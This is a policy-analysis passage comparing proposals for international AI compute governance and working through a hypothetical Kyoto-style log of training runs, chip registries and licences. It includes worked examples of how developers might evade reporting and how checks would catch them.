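Larsen has since proposed, with Dean, a scheme that could begin sooner (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, November 2026). Companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing between uses, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 per cent on making its models more capable and 19 per cent on serving customers. Larsen and Dean would cap the first share at 15 per cent. Companies would not have to report individual runs, so they would gain nothing by splitting one in two. They could still put work in the wrong category, and auditors would have to decide, for instance, whether an experiment was about safety or performance.

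### The proposals side by side

The table covers the main designs. None of them is law anywhere.

| Proposal | Who declares | Who holds the data | Approval first? | What checks the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | States, for runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP on their territory | A central agency | Yes, from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Access to code and data, monitored chips |
| Belfield | Developers and data centres | National regulators and auditors | Perhaps later | Usage reports, audits, an international agency that monitors the national systems |
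| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Developers above a threshold | Probably national AI safety institutes | No, but the institutes can order a pause | Audits of models, security and management |
| Baker and colleagues | Developers, data centres and states | Depends on the treaty, with technology to protect secrets | Depends on the treaty | Up to six separate layers |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | AI companies, by publishing their research | Everyone | For extra chips and robots, through permits | Monitored data centres and outside researchers |
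| Christoph | Developers | A regulator | Developers need permits, but nobody clears each run | Random audits |

Belfield's design comes closest to Kyoto's division of work, with national authorities collecting the details and an international body overseeing them. But his agency would mostly review the national systems, as Kyoto's expert teams did, and he does not describe a computer system that checks each report. Plan A is closer to Kyoto in having national caps and tradable permits, but much further from it in making the underlying information public.

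All of these treaties need governments that can collect the information at home, and some of their supporters have become more interested in starting with domestic rules. In Plan A, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. A month after publishing it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to pace the US frontier* that it might be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries later. They thought this would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced.

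## A national-plus-central log applied to AI training runs

Belfield's plan would come close to the Kyoto arrangement if it had a central computer to check each report. The system below is a hypothetical illustration, not anyone's proposal. The judgements about it are inferred from the Kyoto record and recent research on how governments could verify AI agreements.

### From the developer to the log

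Suppose a treaty requires a report on every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP and a permit for every run above 10²⁶. The system could work like this:

1. Data centre operators register their sites and chips with the country where each site stands.
2. A developer describes a planned run to its own national authority. If the run needs a permit, the authority examines the developer's safety plans and decides whether to issue one.
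3. The authority sends a short standard record to the central log. The code, training data and test results stay in the country.
4. The log checks the record and asks every country that hosts some of the chips to confirm its part.
5. The log sends back an approval or an error code, and the developer can start only after an approval.
6. After the run, the authority reports the actual dates and FLOP. The log then compares the work declared at each site with what the chips there could have done.

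A record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who or what could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A-2027-0014 | The log, if someone has already used the number |
| Site | Data centre 7, Country A | The host country |
| Chips | 100,000, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | The data centre's owner or the chip maker |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | Billing and power records |
| Planned FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ | A calculation from the chips and dates, but only roughly |
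| Permit | Number and date of issue | The authority that issued it |

The record leaves out most of what a developer would want to hide. Baker and colleagues point out that information about who owns chips is less sensitive than a full account of how a company uses them, which would include its models and algorithms. But rivals would still like to know the size and timing of a developer's next big run, so the records would have to stay secret.

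Waiting for the log would matter less to AI developers than it did to carbon traders. A developer planning a 90-day run can file weeks ahead, so a day's outage would usually cost it nothing. An outage just as the chips became available could be expensive, though. At $2 an hour per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in one calculation, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day. The permit would probably be the slowest step, because people have to decide whether to grant it.

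### The Kyoto checks, one by one

The UNFCCC's 2005 list contains at least 140 numbered checks. The first 46 are technical, and the rest apply the treaty's rules. The log ran the checks in groups. If a proposal failed in one group, the log usually skipped the remaining groups and sent back a code for the failure.

Many of the checks deal with details such as expiry dates for forestry credits. The main ones compare with a log of training runs as follows:

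| Kyoto check | Version for training runs | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| The message comes from a registry that the log recognises | The message comes from a recognised national authority | Yes |
| The message is complete and correctly coded | The same | Yes |
| Nobody has used the transaction number before | Nobody has used the run identifier before | Yes |
| A completed or rejected transaction can't be completed later | A finished or refused run can't start again under its old identifier | Yes |
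| The units are not part of another transaction | Nobody has booked the chips for another run on the same dates | Yes, once operators have registered their sites |
| Both countries are eligible to trade | Reviewers have accepted the national system of every country involved | Yes, but only with regular reviews |
| The units exist and the registry holds them | The chips exist and are at the named site | Needs a substitute: a chip registry |
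| A country creates no more units than its assigned amount | The planned FLOP fits the permit | Needs a substitute: a limit that someone has set |
| New project credits do not exceed the verified reductions | The FLOP declared after the run match the work done | Needs a substitute: a measurement of computation |
| The seller keeps its required reserve | None, because nobody sells past training | No |
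| Nobody has cancelled or retired the units | None, because training does not use up a chip | No |
| Units move to the next period only within set limits | None, because a run belongs to no accounting period | No |

The check for double booking is probably the most useful check that carries over. Suppose a site has 50,000 chips. One record books 40,000 of them from March to May, and another books 20,000 from April to June. Bookings for April and May would total 60,000, so the log would automatically reject the second record.

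The log could also reject impossible figures. At full speed, 100,000 of the chips in the sample record could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a plan to perform 10²⁷ FLOP on them in that time must contain an error.

A wrong entry that looks plausible is harder to catch. According to the UNFCCC, the Kyoto log checked that an account number was within the allowed range, but it kept no list of accounts and couldn't check whether the registry had entered the intended one. A log of training runs would have the same problem with a valid code for the wrong data centre. This is why the host country is asked to confirm the booking in step 4.

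The checks that carry over would mostly catch mistakes. A developer that wants to hide a run can submit a correctly formatted record of a smaller one, or submit nothing. Most of the checks that could expose this do not carry over and would need substitutes.

### 100,000 chips and a gap in the accounts

Suppose the developer in the sample record finishes its run and declares 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as planned, with no other work at the site. The log assumes that the chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation:

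100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That leaves about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained. The gap is larger than the permit threshold, so the developer could have done a second large run without a permit.

The Kyoto log sent registries numbered notifications of actions they had to take, such as cancelling certain units, typically within 30 days. After the deadline, it checked whether they had done so. The AI log could send a similar notification giving the national authority 30 days to explain the gap.

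There may be an innocent explanation. The chips may have stood idle, or served customers using a finished model. They may also have run more slowly than the log assumed. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can be anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, with about 50 per cent common in training. The result depends heavily on the figure the log chooses:

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated total (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Above the permit threshold? |
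|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | No |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

If the chips really averaged about 26 per cent, the developer told the exact truth.

Baker and colleagues would assume a high utilisation, so that a developer could not gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than inspectors expected. This would cause false alarms about honest developers whose engineers are less skilled. To reduce these, inspectors could base the assumed figure on what similar work has achieved elsewhere, and even help slow developers catch up. The United States and China seem unlikely to give each other's engineers such help, which Baker and colleagues acknowledge would amount to transferring technology.

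The method also works better for large gaps than for small ones. At this site, each percentage point of utilisation equals about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so an error of two points could hide a run above the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also the EU's threshold. A developer could also combine some spare capacity at a known site with a small secret site. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall threshold. In the example, the log would then send a query at any assumed utilisation above about 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent under the full threshold.

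If the authority's answer is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues list further steps: a closer investigation of the site, access to more of the developer's information, a temporary shutdown of the chips, or a partial penalty. Just as the Kyoto log blocked disputed units, a log of training runs could block new runs at the site until someone explains the gap, although the developer would already have the model from any secret run.

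A developer could avoid leaving a gap by declaring 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run that needed only 2 × 10²⁶ and using the difference for something else. Kyoto's designers anticipated a related problem. Several errors could cancel out in a registry's totals, so they also planned for the log to compare serial numbers regularly, even when the totals matched.

The equivalent for training is to check individual runs as well as the site's total, by repeating parts of the declared work. Inspectors would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

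### One run in two countries

Suppose a developer trains one model at two sites, one in Country A and the other in Country B, using 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the run needs a permit, though neither part would need one on its own. Both parts are above the reporting threshold, so the log receives two records. If the records carry the same run identifier, the log can add them up and flag the missing permit.

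A dishonest developer would request a separate identifier for each of the two parts of a training run, where an honest one would use the same identifier for both. Owners of Kyoto units could not do this, because a unit kept its original number when it moved abroad. A training run has no identifier until someone assigns one, and at first only the developer knows that the two parts belong together.

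The log would then have to check for similarities between records, such as two customers with the same parent company or rentals of the same type of chip on the same dates. A match would justify an inquiry, but it wouldn't prove that the records describe a single training run, since a company training two unrelated models would produce the same records.

Investigators could also look for data passing between the sites, but the traffic may be easy to disguise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions INTELLECT-1, a model whose training sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes.

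Splitting the run further would defeat even a search for similar records. If the developer divided it into 13 parts of about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each would fall below the reporting threshold and the log would receive no records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have appeared as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP. A lower threshold would catch smaller pieces, but it would also require many more reports from people who have nothing to hide.

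Counting by customer would work better. The same paper describes a proposal for cloud providers to keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold. The provider would not have to look at the customer's data or code. But each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer that rents from three companies may stay below the warning level at all of them. A central log could add the three totals. Of all the tasks in this design, this is the strongest reason for a central system, because no single provider or government could do it alone.

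The log would depend on careful identity checks, since a developer could rent chips through companies that appear unrelated. The weak checks in the Danish carbon registry are an example of what to avoid.

The rules would also have to say which later training based on a model counts as part of the original run. A developer can train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that needs much less computation. It can also improve a finished model with extra training, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original FLOP.

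### Runs that nobody records

A Kyoto unit existed only as an entry in a registry, so a company could not sell a unit that wasn't in one. But a training run produces a model whether or not the developer logs it, so rejecting a run from the log has little force on its own.

This is a serious objection, but it depends on comparing a training run with the wrong part of the Kyoto system. Like training runs, emissions happened whether or not anyone recorded them, since a factory could burn coal without holding any units. Countries reported these emissions in national inventories, which were separate from the registries.

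A log of training runs would therefore also need an inventory of computing, which governments have yet to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found in April 2026 that the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that developers reported, with no independent technical way to verify them.

Several kinds of outside records could supply data for an inventory. The paper rates how close each kind is to use, with "near-term" meaning it needs engineering work but no new fundamental research.

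| Record | Readiness | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing records | Usable now | Developers' own data centres, and customers who use several providers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers who divide their work among providers or countries |
| Registry of advanced chips | Near-term | Smuggled chips, and older ones that nobody has registered |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | The difference between AI training and other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
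| Visits by inspectors | Usable now | What happens between visits |

Power monitoring deserves some caution because, according to the paper, nobody has published figures on how often it would mistake other computing for AI training. The paper also describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but the customers in that test were not trying to hide anything.

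Each record has gaps that another could partly fill. A developer that avoids cloud companies still has to buy chips, and a large site that buys smuggled chips still needs electricity. A central log could combine the records, but someone would have to make suppliers send them.

### Finding a second witness

A Kyoto transfer had a registry at each end, but a training run may have only one declarant, the developer.

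Many Kyoto transactions also involved only one registry. When a government created units, for example, the log checked the number against the country's assigned amount. A second party's record is therefore useful but not essential if the log has reliable reference data from elsewhere.

If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's records are an obvious check on its report. The provider already records the number and type of chips, the hours used and often the power consumed, for billing. Suppose the developer declares 60,000 chips for 60 days, or about 86 million chip-hours, and the provider's bill covers 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million. The log can detect the difference without any data on utilisation.

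A developer that owns its data centre sends no such bill to anyone. The chip maker can then provide partial evidence, because it knows how many chips it delivered. That number puts an upper limit on how much computing the developer could have done, if nobody else supplied it with chips. The chip maker does not know how many of the chips were switched on.

The developer, the data centre and the national authority may all answer to the same government. A state that wanted to conceal a military project could tell all three what to write, and their records would agree, as those for the Ukrainian coal heaps did. Baker and colleagues suggest making cloud providers and host governments responsible for reporting violations. If inspectors later found a violation that neither had reported, this would suggest that one or both had been involved. This gives an honest cloud provider a good reason to report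 violations, but it gives much less reason to a state running its own secret project, which has already decided to break the agreement.

Employees are a more independent source. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might report a false declaration. They also propose that developers regularly send staff to an office that inspectors control, so that a person with something to report does not stand out. Inspectors there could show an engineer the log's official record of a run she worked on and ask whether it is right.

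### Few runs and many chips

Large training runs are likely to be far rarer than Kyoto transactions. If each of the five to ten companies that Belfield had in mind planned five runs a year above the permit threshold, the log would receive 25 to 50 permit records a year. A small office could read them all, and its staff might notice something odd that no rule covers.

An automatic log may not be worth its cost for so few runs. It makes more sense for chips, which are too numerous to track by hand. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023.

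The Kyoto checks also suit a numbered chip better than a training run, because a chip sale has a buyer and a seller, often in different countries. A chip log could check that the manufacturer had issued the number, that the seller owned the chip and had not already sold it, and that the buyer's country was eligible to receive it. The buyer would then confirm that the chip had arrived.

Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread a run over sites with only about 5,000 chips each. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining a chip registry with export controls and production limits.

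Counting chips would be enough for some agreements. Baker and colleagues point out that if a treaty limited only how much computing capacity each country could own, inspectors would not have to find out how it was used. They would only have to make sure that nobody had an undeclared cluster. A treaty that limited training would need more than a chip log.

Unlike a Kyoto unit, a chip works just as well after it disappears from the records. So inspectors would have to find and count the chips already in use, then keep checking a sample of them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start making visits and using security cameras immediately if governments allowed it.

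Chips might also confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply shows the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could use another device to fake the reply.

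A log of permits would copy Kyoto even more closely than a log of runs would. A permit for 10²⁶ FLOP, like a Kyoto unit, would exist only as an entry. The log could check that a country had issued no more permits than its cap allowed, and a developer would retire each permit after using it. These steps would correspond to Kyoto's checks on caps and retirement, which have no equivalent in a log of runs. But a developer could still train a model without a permit, so the permit log would still need the inventory.

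Permits also have a problem that carbon units did not. As developers find more efficient methods, a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP will allow a more capable model each year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same to the climate whether a factory emits it this year or next. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts regularly adjust the threshold, using tests that show when models reach a given level of ability with less computation than before. The log could apply a new threshold within a day, but governments would probably take much longer to agree on one.

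### Judging whether a run is safe

A computer can check that a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a permit for 3 × 10²⁶, but it can't decide whether the developer has protected the model against theft or how much risk is acceptable. Baker and colleagues argue more broadly that even if inspectors proved that a model stayed under a FLOP limit or passed a certain test, it would still be unclear whether the limit or test addressed the real danger.

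Kyoto's designers left such judgements to people. Likewise, national experts would judge a planned run, and the AI log would check only that the right authority had issued a permit covering the run.

A government might approve almost anything its own companies want to do, as happened with many joint implementation projects. Governments have at least as much reason to be lenient with AI companies, which they may regard as vital to their economies and armed forces.

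Because there are few training runs, an international team could review every permit decision, rather than a sample, and recommend suspending a country whose approvals were careless. The team would need to see safety plans and test results, so rivals would worry about spies. Secure computers could let outsiders run agreed tests on a model without seeing its contents, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the hardware features this requires still need research before governments could depend on them for AI agreements. Until then, reviewers would probably have to rely on summaries written by the authority they were reviewing.

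### Chips that need a licence to run

A training run can happen whether or not anyone records it, but chips could be designed to work properly only with a valid digital licence. The authority would issue licences only for runs that the log had approved. In one design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Carrying out a run without an entry in the log would then be about as hard as making a Kyoto sale without a registry.

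Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such controls to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker. A query about unexplained FLOP is more like a tax audit, which happens when the money may already be gone.

The necessary chips do not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If the work began at the end of 2026, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

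Until then, developers could keep using older chips. Replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to Baker and colleagues, and Nvidia has sold many more since 2023. The locks would also have to resist owners who could take their time dismantling the chips. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in the built-in security features of Intel and its competitor AMD.

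It is also unclear who should issue the licences.

- **The central log.** It could then refuse a run as firmly as the Kyoto log refused a transfer. But whoever controlled it could shut down a country's AI industry, so few governments would agree to it. It would also attract far more capable attackers than the carbon thieves of 2011.
- **Several governments together.** No single country could then block or approve a run alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this idea speculative and reports that nobody has built a prototype. It's also unclear what would happen if one government did not answer.
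- **Each country for its own chips.** Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a few designated chips in each country approve all the licences, while outsiders monitor every message to and from them. A central log could then see each licence without being able to refuse it.

National licensing looks the most acceptable, because it does not let a foreign power turn off anyone's chips. The log would not clear runs in advance, but large runs would be much harder to hide. National licensing would also make log outages less dangerous. If the log issued the licences itself, each one would have to last longer than any likely breakdown.

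Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose a built-in limit that would stop a chip after a fixed number of FLOP. Even with this limit, someone would still have to record which chips had worked together on each run, because large runs use many chips at once and a counter on one chip can't show whether the others were working on the same model. In the example with 100,000 chips, each one performed only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, far below any threshold in current law.
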